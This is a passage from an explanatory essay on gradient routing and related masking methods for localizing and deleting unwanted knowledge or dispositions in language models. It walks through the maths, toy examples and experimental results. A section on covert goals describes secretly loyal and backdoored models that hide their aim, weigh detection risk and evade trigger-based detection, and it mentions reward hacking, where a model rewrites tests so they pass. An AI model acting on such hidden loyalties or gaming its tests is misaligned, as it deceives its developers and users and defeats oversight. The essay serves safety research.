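# Training methods that localize dispositions: gradient routing and the removal of covert goals

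## What does it mean to confine a disposition to part of a network?

Gradient routing is a way of training a neural network in which the developer decides beforehand which parts of the network may learn from which training examples. It is mainly used to remove something unwanted that the developer expects the training data to teach. The developer sets part of the network aside, steers the unwanted learning into it, and deletes that part when training ends. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on, among other things, a language model's knowledge of virology. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to behavior, in language models that learn to cheat on their training tasks. It is much less clear that the method could handle an aim that somebody has deliberately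 hidden in a model, such as loyalty to one person.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training runs the network on an example, compares the output with the wanted output, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient gives, for that example, the direction and amount by which each parameter should change to reduce the loss. (Strictly, mathematicians give the name to the opposite direction, hence the minus sign below.) Computers obtain it by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. A training step then moves every parameter a little:

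$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z$ for the example, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately through a wide row of units called neurons. Both blocks add their results to a running vector that every later layer takes as input, so all later layers can use what an early layer computes.

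Training a language model usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep training it to predict the next word, using a smaller set of responses that they want it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function scores its attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A reward function rarely measures exactly what the developer wants. If a program earns full reward for passing a test, a model may learn to replace the test with one that always passes, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

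An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer adds to an already trained model, often while holding the original parameters fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, adds low-rank matrices to the existing weights, as the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains. "Low-rank" means that each added matrix is the product of two thin ones. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Ward and colleagues use a different kind of adapter, which adds extra neurons alongside each MLP. The developer can later remove either kind. Deleting part of a network, or setting it to zero, is called ablation. In gradient routing, the developer ablates the removable part, which has absorbed the unwanted learning, and releases the retained part.

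### Capability and disposition

In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues distinguish two kinds of processing behind any given behaviour, which helps specify what should end up in the removable part. A capability is processing that the network needs in order to engage in the behaviour. A disposition is processing that is not a capability but still determines the probabilities of the network's possible outputs. In their example, an agent moves about a grid of coloured tiles. Detecting a red tile and computing the shortest path to it are capabilities with respect to walking to red tiles. A component that takes in the shortest paths to a red tile and a blue tile, and gives high probability to the moves that lead to the red one, is a disposition.

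For a less artificial case, suppose two language models are equally able to break into a computer. Both can find the flaw in a server's software and write code to exploit it, and they score the same on a computer security exam. When each is asked to repair a slow server, both do so, but one also breaks into a neighboring machine. The models have the same capability but different dispositions, and no test of knowledge would reveal the difference.

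The definitions are informal, as Cloud and colleagues say, and they depend on the behaviour in question. If the behaviour is "breaks into computers when nobody is watching" rather than "breaks into computers", working out whether anybody is watching counts as a capability, because the behaviour cannot occur without it. So there is no fixed boundary inside a network between capabilities and dispositions. This matters for hidden goals, where much of the behaviour consists of choosing when to act.

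Distinguishing dispositions from skills is useful because skills overlap. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need much of the same knowledge, and a model that lost it would be no use to either. Two behaviours are entangled when they depend on the same internal processing, so that removing one harms the other. Removing only the disposition to attack would, if it worked, preserve the skills a defender needs. Cloud and colleagues speculate that dispositions are easy to localize during training but hard to ablate without disrupting the rest of the model.

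### Why the place has to be chosen first

Ordinary training doesn't confine a behaviour to a particular part of a network. A toy network with two parameters illustrates this. Let the output be $(a+b)x$, let the target output be $x$, and start both parameters at zero. The gradients for $a$ and $b$ are the same, so training moves them in step until each equals one half. Any other pair adding up to one would have produced the same loss, and training doesn't favour a pair in which one parameter produces the whole output. Deleting $b$ afterwards leaves half of the behaviour in place. If the developer instead blocks the gradient to $a$ from the beginning, $b$ goes to one, $a$ stays at zero, and deleting $b$ removes the whole behaviour.

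In real networks, other behaviours use the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, on handwritten digits from 5 to 9 only. They then trained a new decoder on all ten digits, giving it just half of the code. It rebuilt the digits 0 to 4, which the encoder had never seen, about as accurately as the others, with an average pixel error of 0.08 for both groups. Presumably the strokes and curves that make up an 8 also serve for a 3. Someone looking for the part of that network that encodes a 3 would not have found a part that did only that.

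Sharing of this kind seems to improve a model's performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) divided the MLP neurons of a language model into two groups, let text that recurred in the training data update one group, and let all other text update the other. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any deletion, which the paper attributes to the loss of neurons that every example can update. That experiment separated the data strictly in both directions, and a scheme that lets ordinary examples update the whole network would not necessarily lose as much performance. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training does not sort a network's functions into separate parts because sharing neurons improves prediction.

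One could still train normally and look for the behaviour afterwards. For example, the "knowledge neurons" technique, one of several that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares, scores each neuron by its contribution to the model's prediction of a fact. It uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient of the prediction with respect to the neuron as the neuron's activity rises from zero to its actual level. A researcher can then ablate or edit the neurons with the highest scores. The scores may become outdated when training continues. *Navigating by Old Maps* finds that gradient-based scores are better than the alternatives at predicting which components will matter after an update, although they identify only some of those components.

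Pruning a network according to such a map has a poor record. Cloud and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lo and colleagues in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly with further training. They suggest that the pruning may have missed its target because it is so difficult to identify the precise sub-network for a task after training. Hidden behaviour poses an additional problem, because scoring a neuron's contribution to a behaviour requires inputs on which the behaviour appears. If a model misbehaves only in circumstances that the searcher has not thought of, the searcher cannot compute the score.

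Gradient routing avoids the search by choosing the location before training starts. It masks gradients depending on the training example, so that chosen examples update only chosen parameters. In a talk titled *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) said of the learning, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." He contrasted this with penalizing a model for showing what it has learned, which may only teach the model to keep a capability but not show it in situations where it is penalized.

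Masking gradients can keep new learning out of a model's existing parameters, but it does not remove knowledge they already hold. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new components to a language model that had already finished pretraining, masked gradients so that hazardous material could update only those components, and then removed them. With masking alone, the remaining model still scored 68.4% on the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Timing may be less of a problem for dispositions, since a model can acquire a habit such as reward hacking late in training, when it already has its skills. A developer can then add an empty adapter just before the stage that is likely to teach the habit, as Ward and colleagues do. This approach assumes that the original parameters do not already contain much of the disposition.

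### From mixtures of experts to gradient routing

Networks with separable parts are much older than large language models. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton published *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* in 1991. In a mixture of experts, several expert networks specialize in different parts of the input space, and a gating network sets how much weight each one gets on a given input (Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, 2013). The experts develop their specialties during training, and these need not make sense to a person. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) showed that the original design can fail badly at dividing even simple images of digits and clothing among its experts.

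Developers can set the division by hand if they have labels. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gave each domain of text its own experts, which a developer could add, mix, or remove to restrict an unwanted domain. This requires domain labels on the training text, which can be ambiguous and hard to get, so *EMO* (2026) groups text by document instead. DEMix also keeps its experts apart during computation, so an expert for one domain contributes nothing to processing text from another. Gradient routing, which appeared in October 2024, was new in this line of work because it confined learning to parts of the network without also confining computation, so all parts can help process every example.

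### Covert goals

A covert goal is an aim that someone has trained into a model and hidden from its users or its developer. The kind that has received the most attention is the secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state or a company executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power.

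A companion post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This excludes some cases that look the same from outside. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who built it, in which case it was not a secret loyalty.

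Much of the research on hidden behaviour concerns backdoors. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a fixed feature such as a particular phrase, and then does something the attacker chose in advance. For example, the model might insert a security flaw into code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents could install a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

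A loyalty can work without any trigger. The attacker gives the model an aim, such as "advance X's interests", and the model has to work out how to pursue it. This requires it to represent who X is and what X wants, recognize opportunities to act, estimate the risk of detection, and choose an action that would help. The same model might act in one conversation and hold back in a very similar one because it judged the second too risky. Some backdoor detection methods search for the smallest change to an input that forces a given output, since a trigger makes that change unusually small. These methods may find no unusually small change if the model judges each situation before acting.

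There are intermediate cases. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes loyalties by how broadly they activate and by how wide a range of actions they can produce, and these can vary independently. For example, a model could scheme in open-ended ways for a principal only after seeing a password, or it could look for an opportunity in every conversation but take only one narrow action. The demonstrations so far have been narrow. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open models to favour a principal under specific conditions, and auditors who could only converse with the models failed to tell them from normal ones in realistic conditions. According to the agenda, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

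A developer who tries to confine a covert goal to a removable part of the network may not succeed. A backdoor needs little more than a link between a trigger and a response, which might fit in a few added neurons. But a loyalty that requires judgement uses the model's understanding of people, its planning, and its ability to tell who is watching, all of which the model also needs for honest work. Perhaps only a small amount of processing directs these abilities towards serving the principal, and deleting it would leave a useful and harmless model. Training could also spread the goal through the abilities themselves.

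Gradient routing also requires trust in those who carry it out. Someone chooses the removable part, someone deletes it before release, and a monitor (a classifier, a program or a person) flags the examples that show the unwanted behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026), which surveys threats of this kind, distinguishes attackers partly by their access. A terrorist group might poison public datasets, but the developer would still control every step of the routing. An insider has legitimate access to the training infrastructure and data, and a misaligned AI system working inside the company might too. In that case, whoever wants to install the loyalty may also set the masks.

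## How does gradient routing control where something is learned?

Gradient routing changes only the backpropagation stage of an ordinary training step. The developer's masks set how much of the gradient from a given example reaches each part of the network. The network still makes its prediction with all of its parameters, and the loss still measures the error as usual.

### The routed derivative

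Cloud and colleagues define the method on a network's computational graph. Each node in the graph is a quantity that the network stores or computes, such as a parameter or the activity of a neuron. An edge runs from one node to another if the network uses the value at one directly to compute the value at the other. The loss $L$ is the final node. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the edges, and gradient routing puts an extra factor on each edge. In a slightly simplified notation, the rule is

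$$G_i(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha_i(v,u)\; G_i(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

- $i$ is the number of the training example.
- $G_i(v)$ is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to node $v$ on that example. At the loss itself its value is 1, and the calculation works back from there.
- $u$ stands in turn for each node that depends directly on $v$, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $\partial u/\partial v$ is an ordinary derivative, the rate at which $u$ changes when $v$ changes slightly.
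- $\alpha_i(v,u)$ is the mask weight on the edge from $v$ to $u$ for example $i$. The developer chooses it.

If every mask weight is 1, this is the usual chain rule. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, and a weight of one half halves it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so the training step pushes the parameters that feed into that edge towards a larger error on that example. Because the formula computes each derivative from those of later nodes, a weight also affects the gradients of everything earlier that feeds into its edge. For example, blocking the gradient at a neuron's output also blocks it for that neuron's incoming weights.

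In code this takes one line per layer. Cloud and colleagues give it for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output and `x` is the input to the next layer. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but treats them as constants, so backpropagation stops there. The two terms add up to `act` for any mask, so the next layer gets the same input it would get without routing. But only the non-constant term has a derivative, so the gradient that flows back into `act` is the usual one multiplied by `mask`.

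Gradient routing leaves the forward pass (the calculation of the prediction) unchanged. All parts of the network help with the prediction, but only some of them learn from it. When a flagged text about viruses goes through a language model, the neurons that handle grammar still do so, and the removable part can therefore learn virology without first learning English.

Gradient routing adds little computation, because masking a layer's output takes only one multiplication per number in that output, far fewer than the surrounding matrix multiplications require. Storing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take an enormous amount of memory, so Cloud and colleagues sort the examples into a few categories, give each category one mask, and mask only a few layers.

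### One training step by hand

Take the earlier toy network again, now with a retained parameter $r$ and a removable parameter $f$. Its prediction is $(r+f)x$, and its loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((r+f)x - y\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \big((r+f)x - y\big)\,x$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 1, the learning rate (the step size $\eta$) is 0.1, and both parameters start at 0. The prediction is 0, the loss is 0.5, and both gradients are −1. An ordinary step subtracts 0.1 × (−1) from each parameter, which moves both to 0.1. The prediction rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.32.

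Now suppose a monitor has flagged the example, and the mask weight for $r$ is 0. The prediction, the loss and the gradient for $f$ are the same as before, but the gradient for $r$ becomes 0. The step moves $f$ to 0.1 and leaves $r$ unchanged, giving a prediction of 0.1 and a loss of 0.405.

The routed step makes less progress because only one parameter moves. If training repeats the same example, the ordinary network needs 11 steps to bring its prediction to 0.9, and the routed network needs 22. Doubling the gradient for $f$ would make up the difference in this toy case. (When Ward and colleagues route flagged samples into an adapter during reinforcement learning, they do double that adapter's gradient.)

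The result also depends on the starting value of $r$. If $r$ had already been at 0.4 when the flagged examples arrived, the prediction would have started at 0.4 too, and $f$ would have learned only the missing 0.6. Deleting $f$ would then return the prediction to 0.4, because $f$ learns only what the rest of the network does not already supply.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues built the masks into a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They first tried it on a 28-million-parameter Transformer, which they trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted a model that could not handle stories about trees. The material to remove was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, which was one story in five.

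The first step, Expand, adds removable neurons to the model. The researchers added 64 randomly initialized neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers, 320 in all. They chose MLPs partly because earlier research suggested that Transformers store facts there. When they tried routing to attention heads instead, the later deletion did more damage to the rest of the model.

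The Route step trained the whole model from scratch to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new neurons learned from every token at the full rate. The original neurons in those five layers learned at a rate set by a mask weight, which depended on how typical the token was of tree stories. The weight for "tree", which occurred only in those stories, was −0.75, so the original neurons moved away from predicting the word. "Bird" was about four times as common in tree stories as elsewhere, and its weight works out to about 0.27 under the published settings. "Room" was more common in other stories and had a weight of 1, so the original neurons learned from it at the full rate.

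In the ablate stage, the researchers delete the 320 neurons. They then repair the model by fine-tuning it on 64 stories without trees, usually for no more than two steps.

To check that the routing mattered, the researchers trained a control model in the same way but without masks. Deleting its 320 extra neurons hardly changed its performance. A model of this size can therefore spare that many neurons, so the routed model's loss of ability must come from what training had put in them.

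The negative mask weight raises a different worry, that the retained part may learn to push the prediction away from the right answer. In the two-parameter network, if $r$ has a mask weight of −0.75 instead of 0, each step moves $f$ up and $r$ down by three quarters as much. Training settles only when their sum reaches 1, with $f$ at 4 and $r$ at −3. Deleting $f$ then leaves a prediction of −3, which is much worse than the 0 of a network that has never seen the example. In that case, high error after deletion would show that the retained part had learned to push the prediction the wrong way, and a little retraining might undo that.

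Cloud and colleagues considered this possibility, which they called an "internal tug of war", but their preliminary measurements suggest that it doesn't explain the results. On text from tree stories, they compared the ablated model with one trained without any tree stories. The ablated model did worse on the tokens they had not routed and better on the tokens they had routed. Suppression of particular words should have produced the opposite pattern.

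The sample stories are less reassuring. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree", a model trained only on stories without trees wrote fluently about an oak tree called Bob who goes to a shop to buy thread, so it evidently hadn't learned what an oak tree is. The ablated model continued the same opening in broken sentences. Given an unrelated opening about a girl named Lily, it wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", presumably leaving out the word "tree". A few samples aren't conclusive, but the ablated model looks more like one that can't produce a word than one that never learned it.

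Deletion can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to remove. Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biological text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Fine-tuning on ordinary pages for 32 steps repaired most of this general damage. After this and a short relearning test on two biology texts, the loss on ordinary pages was 0.03 above its original level.

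Repair of this kind is harder to justify when the target is a disposition, because further training could change how the model tends to behave. If the developer's data or reward taught the unwanted behaviour, the same data or reward could teach it again. Cloud and colleagues note that a developer would have to release the model directly after deletion or repair it only with data known to be good.

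### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. SGTM sets aside a small, removable part of every Transformer block. In their 254-million-parameter model, trained on English Wikipedia, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block, along with the weights leading into and out of them. All other parameters belonged to the retained part.

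A classifier sorts training examples into three classes. It flags those it confidently assigns to the unwanted subject, labels as clean those it confidently assigns to something else, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

| Class of data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Removable part | Retained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Normal | Gradients of the retained part set to zero | Learns | Does not learn |
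| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Learns | Learns |
| Known to be clean | Removable part set to zero | Normal | Does not learn | Learns |

Expand, Route, Ablate has no counterpart to this treatment of clean examples, which addresses a problem with unlabelled ones. Unlabelled examples also update the removable part, so ordinary skills can end up there and be lost when it is deleted. In the two-parameter network, deleting $f$ after training on unlabelled examples halves a correct prediction. On a clean example, the network runs without $f$, so its prediction is $rx$ and only $r$ is updated. When clean and unlabelled examples alternate, the unlabelled ones push $r+f$ towards 1 and the clean ones push $r$ towards 1. Both conditions hold only when $r$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, which puts the ordinary skill entirely in the retained part.

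Shilov and colleagues did not need many clean examples for this. They treated a random 10% of the non-biology text in Wikipedia as clean and left the other 90% unlabelled. Ward and colleagues use a similar method called anchor training, in which they train the model with the removable adapter switched off.

### Masking parameters or activations

SGTM also masks different gradients. Cloud and colleagues usually masked the gradients of activations, which are the outputs of neurons or layers. Shilov and colleagues let backpropagation finish normally, then set the gradients of the retained parameters to zero before the update. Both approaches are meant to stop flagged examples from changing the retained parameters, but masking activation gradients does this incompletely and has side effects.

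The incompleteness shows up in a single retained neuron with an incoming weight $w_1$ and an outgoing weight $w_2$. (Leave out the nonlinear function that a real neuron would apply.) The neuron's activity is $h = w_1 x$ and the network's prediction is $w_2 h$, which gives the gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_2 h - y)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_2 h - y)\,w_2\,x$$

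Let $x$, $y$ and $w_1$ be 1, and let $w_2$ be 0.5. The prediction is 0.5, and the gradients are −0.5 for $w_2$ and −0.25 for $w_1$. A mask on the activation $h$ blocks the path back to $w_1$, which stays at 1. But the path from the loss to $w_2$ doesn't go through $h$, so at a learning rate of 0.1, $w_2$ rises to 0.55, and the retained neuron has learned from a flagged example. In a Transformer, the matrices leading out of the MLP neurons and attention heads likewise keep learning from flagged text. In the 2024 experiments, flagged text could also update every layer without a mask. Masking the parameters instead of the activation freezes both $w_1$ and $w_2$.

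The side effects arise because blocking a gradient at one point also changes the gradients for earlier layers. Suppose a removable neuron in the second layer influences the output partly through a retained neuron in the fifth. If a mask blocks the gradient at the retained neuron, the calculation omits that part of the influence. Training then adjusts the removable neuron as though it had no effect on the retained one, although in the forward pass it does. SGTM computes every gradient correctly before using the mask to select which ones to apply, so a flagged example trains the removable part exactly as if the rest of the model were frozen. Shilov and colleagues compare this to training a LoRA adapter.

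This version did better when they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. SGTM left the model with better English and worse Spanish than the 2024 method did, however much of the Spanish text the developer had labelled. The gap was larger when they trained on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. After a full training run, the model with activation masks had about the same losses, on biology and on everything else, as an ordinary model trained without the biology articles for only a fifth as long. Both methods had the same number of removable heads and neurons. Cloud and colleagues had found that the results of gradient routing were sensitive to such choices, so a setting chosen to suit the older method might have narrowed the gap. But tuning would not remove the two flaws in activation masking, because they follow from the chain rule.

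Strict masking limits what the complete model can learn. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology. An ordinary model would have reached the same biology loss with 15% of the computing power, presumably because only one attention head and 64 neurons per block could learn from the flagged articles. This is a problem for developers who might want to offer the complete model to vetted users, such as medical researchers, as well as releasing the ablated one. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version, with 256 removable neurons per block, in which flagged text could also update the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the weights leading out of the MLPs. The complete model's biology loss then matched that of an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computing power. After deletion the figure was 12%, compared with about 1% for the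 strict version, so the deletion was less thorough.

### Confining learning without confining computation

The domain experts of *DEMix Layers* differ from gradient routing in the forward pass. Eight of them take the place of each MLP, one for each domain of text, such as court opinions or medical papers. A gate multiplies the output of each expert $j$ by

$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

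where $d$ is the domain of the training document. One expert in each layer therefore processes the document, and the other seven learn nothing from it because they took no part. The attention blocks are common to all domains and learn from every document.

This separation doesn't necessarily make a model worse. The experiments compared DEMix models with ordinary ones trained with the same amount of compute, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At the smallest size, the DEMix model had a perplexity of 18.4 and the ordinary model 20.6. At the largest size, both had a perplexity of 13.8, although the DEMix model had about five times as many parameters in total. The advantage of separate experts seems to shrink as models grow, at least when each document goes to a single expert.

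Separate computation is more of a drawback when the purpose is removal. An expert can't build on what the others have learned, and it learns from fewer examples. Cloud and colleagues also point out that nothing stops two experts from learning the same thing. Suppose that in the two-parameter network, flagged examples have brought $f$ to 0.9 while $r$ is still 0, and a similar but unflagged example arrives. With gradient routing, both parameters contribute to the prediction, so the remaining error is 0.1 and $r$ moves by only 0.01. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it matters most when some of the labels are missing. In a DEMix layer, the unflagged example would go to the expert containing $r$, where the error would be the full 1 and $r$ would move by 0.1.

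A DEMix model also needs a domain label, or an estimate of the domain, each time it runs, because the gate uses it to select an expert. Gradient routing uses masks only during training, and afterwards the model runs like any other.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* combines the two approaches in a method called REX. In each layer of a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, REX finds the experts used more often for hazardous text than for general text and adds copies of them as the removable part. It also scales down the originals to weaken their hazardous knowledge. On hazardous text, all experts can take part in the computation, but only the copies learn. On general text, the copies are excluded from the computation, as the removable part is for clean examples in SGTM. Two additional loss terms train the router, which picks the experts for each token, to send hazardous text to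 the copies and keep general text away from them. In one 35-billion-parameter model, removing the copies lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3.

### When masks are not enough

A mask controls which examples update a set of weights, but not what else those weights become useful for. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shows how much this can matter.

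The researchers trained an autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers on all ten digits. For the digits 0 to 4, the gradient of the reconstruction error could reach the encoder only through the top 16 numbers of the code. For 5 to 9, it could reach the encoder only through the bottom 16. The decoder used all 32 numbers for every digit. To find out what the bottom half contained, the researchers trained another decoder to rebuild all ten digits from those 16 numbers alone, without letting its training affect the encoder.

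The separation looked almost complete. Averaged over 20 training runs, the bottom half rebuilt digits 5 to 9 with an average pixel error of 0.08, compared with 0.32 for digits 0 to 4. For 0 to 4, the test decoder produced nearly the same picture whatever the input.

But the training also included two forms of regularization, which means extra terms in the loss that favour some internal arrangements over others. An L1 penalty added up the absolute values of the numbers in the code, making every non-zero number costly. A smaller term penalized correlations between the two halves. Leaving these terms out changed the result, as did a variant in which the low digits and the high digits had separate main decoders:

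| Training method | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and regularization | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing and regularization, separate decoders | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing only, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, shared decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Regularization only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The masks alone did not separate the two groups of digits. Without regularization, the bottom half rebuilt both groups almost equally well when the decoders were separate, and it was useless for every digit when the decoder was shared. Regularization alone didn't separate the digits any better.

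The failure of the masks makes sense because blocking the gradient from a picture of a 3 can, at best, make the bottom half like an encoder that has never seen a 3. An encoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 can already represent the other digits well. Adding an L1 penalty helps because the masks applied only to the reconstruction error, so the penalty still reached the whole code. When the network processed a 3, no gradient from the reconstruction error opposed the penalty in the bottom half, so the penalty pushed the numbers there towards zero.

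Cloud and colleagues call the separation of handwritten digits "unnatural" and say that it took a specific setup and heavy regularization. They also tried routing in a larger image classifier, trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The two halves again specialized, but this time accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the masks caused both the specialization and the drop in accuracy, and that the L1 penalty only sharpened the split. How well masks alone can separate two kinds of data therefore seems to depend on how much the data have in common. Routing in a language model would be as difficult as in the digit autoencoder if ordinary text taught the model everything that the unwanted behaviour required, because masking the flagged examples would then keep nothing out of the retained part.

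## What happens to examples that nobody labelled?

A mask can act only on examples that a person or a classifier has flagged. For a training set of billions of words, developers have to rely on classifiers that need little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text. But only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous, and discarding everything it flagged would have removed more than 8% of the training data. Raising the threshold for flagging would spare more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

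Anyone with labels good enough for gradient routing could also use them for data filtering, which means leaving the flagged examples out of training. Filtering is simpler, and if the labels are complete, the model never sees the unwanted material. But the model learns in the usual way from any unwanted examples the labels miss. The main argument for gradient routing is that it seems to handle these missed examples better.

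### How absorption works

Cloud and colleagues noticed that routing a limited set of examples seemed to localize what the network learned from related examples too. They explain this by absorption, the effect that distinguished gradient routing from DEMix layers in the toy network. The hypothesis has three steps:

1. Flagged examples build a feature in the removable part. (A feature here is a piece of processing that detects or represents something.) The feature is useful for more than the flagged examples.
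2. The feature contributes to the network's predictions on related examples that nobody flagged, which reduces the error on them.
3. Because the remaining error is smaller, these examples teach the other parameters less, and the retained part doesn't develop the feature for itself.

In the two-parameter network, suppose flagged examples have brought $f$ to 0.8 while $r$ is still 0. Training then continues on unflagged examples, which raise both parameters equally until they add up to 1, with $f$ at 0.9 and $r$ at 0.1. Deleting $f$ leaves a prediction of 0.1. If the developer had filtered out the flagged examples and trained $r$ alone on the rest, $r$ would have gone to 1.

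This result depends on the flagged examples coming first. Suppose instead that the two kinds arrive in a random mixture from the start, and that a share $p$ of them are flagged. Every example updates $f$, but only the unflagged ones update $r$, so with small steps training ends at

$$r = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

If half the examples are flagged, $r$ ends at one third. That is better than filtering but much worse than 0.1.

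The flagged and unflagged examples also need a feature in common. In the toy network they have the same input $x$, so everything $f$ has learned from the flagged examples applies to the unflagged ones. If the unflagged examples had a different input with separate weights, $f$ would not reduce their error.

Real networks may absorb more than this calculation suggests. A neuron has incoming and outgoing weights, and the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other, so a neuron that already does something useful learns faster. Suppose flagged examples have brought both weights of a removable neuron to 0.9, while both weights of a retained neuron are still 0.1. The two neurons then contribute 0.81 and 0.01 to the prediction. Unflagged examples now move the removable weights nine times as fast as the retained ones, and training ends with contributions of about 0.988 and 0.012. The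 retained neuron has gained 0.002, compared with 0.1 for $r$ in the simpler network. Cloud and colleagues mention this possibility, writing that absorption may amplify the features that cause it. But a real network has far more retained neurons than removable ones, and their small gains could add up.

### Related words and unlabelled stories

Cloud and colleagues routed a single word in a Transformer with 303 million parameters, which they trained on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient in layers 6 to 18 pass through only one dimension of the running vector that connects the layers. The model scores each possible next token using a vector for that token, and after training they ranked the tokens by how closely these vectors lined up with the chosen dimension. Forms of "California" came first, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida",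 "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los", although the researchers had not routed any of these other words. They could also make the model write about California by increasing the value in that dimension while it generated text.

This suggests that training on the routed word built a feature for something like American places, which the model then used for other place names. The result doesn't show how much the model had learned about California elsewhere. Deleting that dimension would presumably make the model worse at writing about Texas too. Absorption can affect related examples that the developer wants the model to learn from, as well as those the developer would have flagged.

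The virology experiment also used narrow labels, with only 20 tokens routed. After the repair and the relearning test, the model's loss on biological text was still 0.18 above its original level, a much larger increase than on ordinary pages. The increase was still 0.17 when the researchers excluded those tokens from the calculation, so the routing had also affected the prediction of other words in biological text.

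The experiment with the 28-million-parameter model of children's stories tested the effect of missing labels more directly. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the stories about trees and treated the rest as ordinary stories. They compared their Expand, Route, Ablate procedure with filtering and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text. Whenever some labels were missing, their procedure raised the loss on tree stories more than either alternative did. When all the tree stories were labelled, RMU raised the loss most, but retraining undid most of the increase.

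The routed model also had a higher loss on stories without trees, and this increase grew with the amount of text that the researchers routed. Some of its higher loss on tree stories may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from the removal of anything specific to trees.

The same experiment included a DEMix model with one expert for labelled stories and another for everything else. Deleting the first expert made the model better at predicting tree stories, unless every tree story had been labelled. The second expert had trained on the unlabelled tree stories along with the much larger set of ordinary ones. The first expert took no part in predicting the unlabelled stories, so it could not learn from them.

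### How much gets through?

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted learning ends up in the retained part, which they call leakage. They used SGTM to remove Spanish from models trained on the bilingual children's stories, and hid a chosen share of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled data. Their largest model had 64 million parameters, and its removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block.

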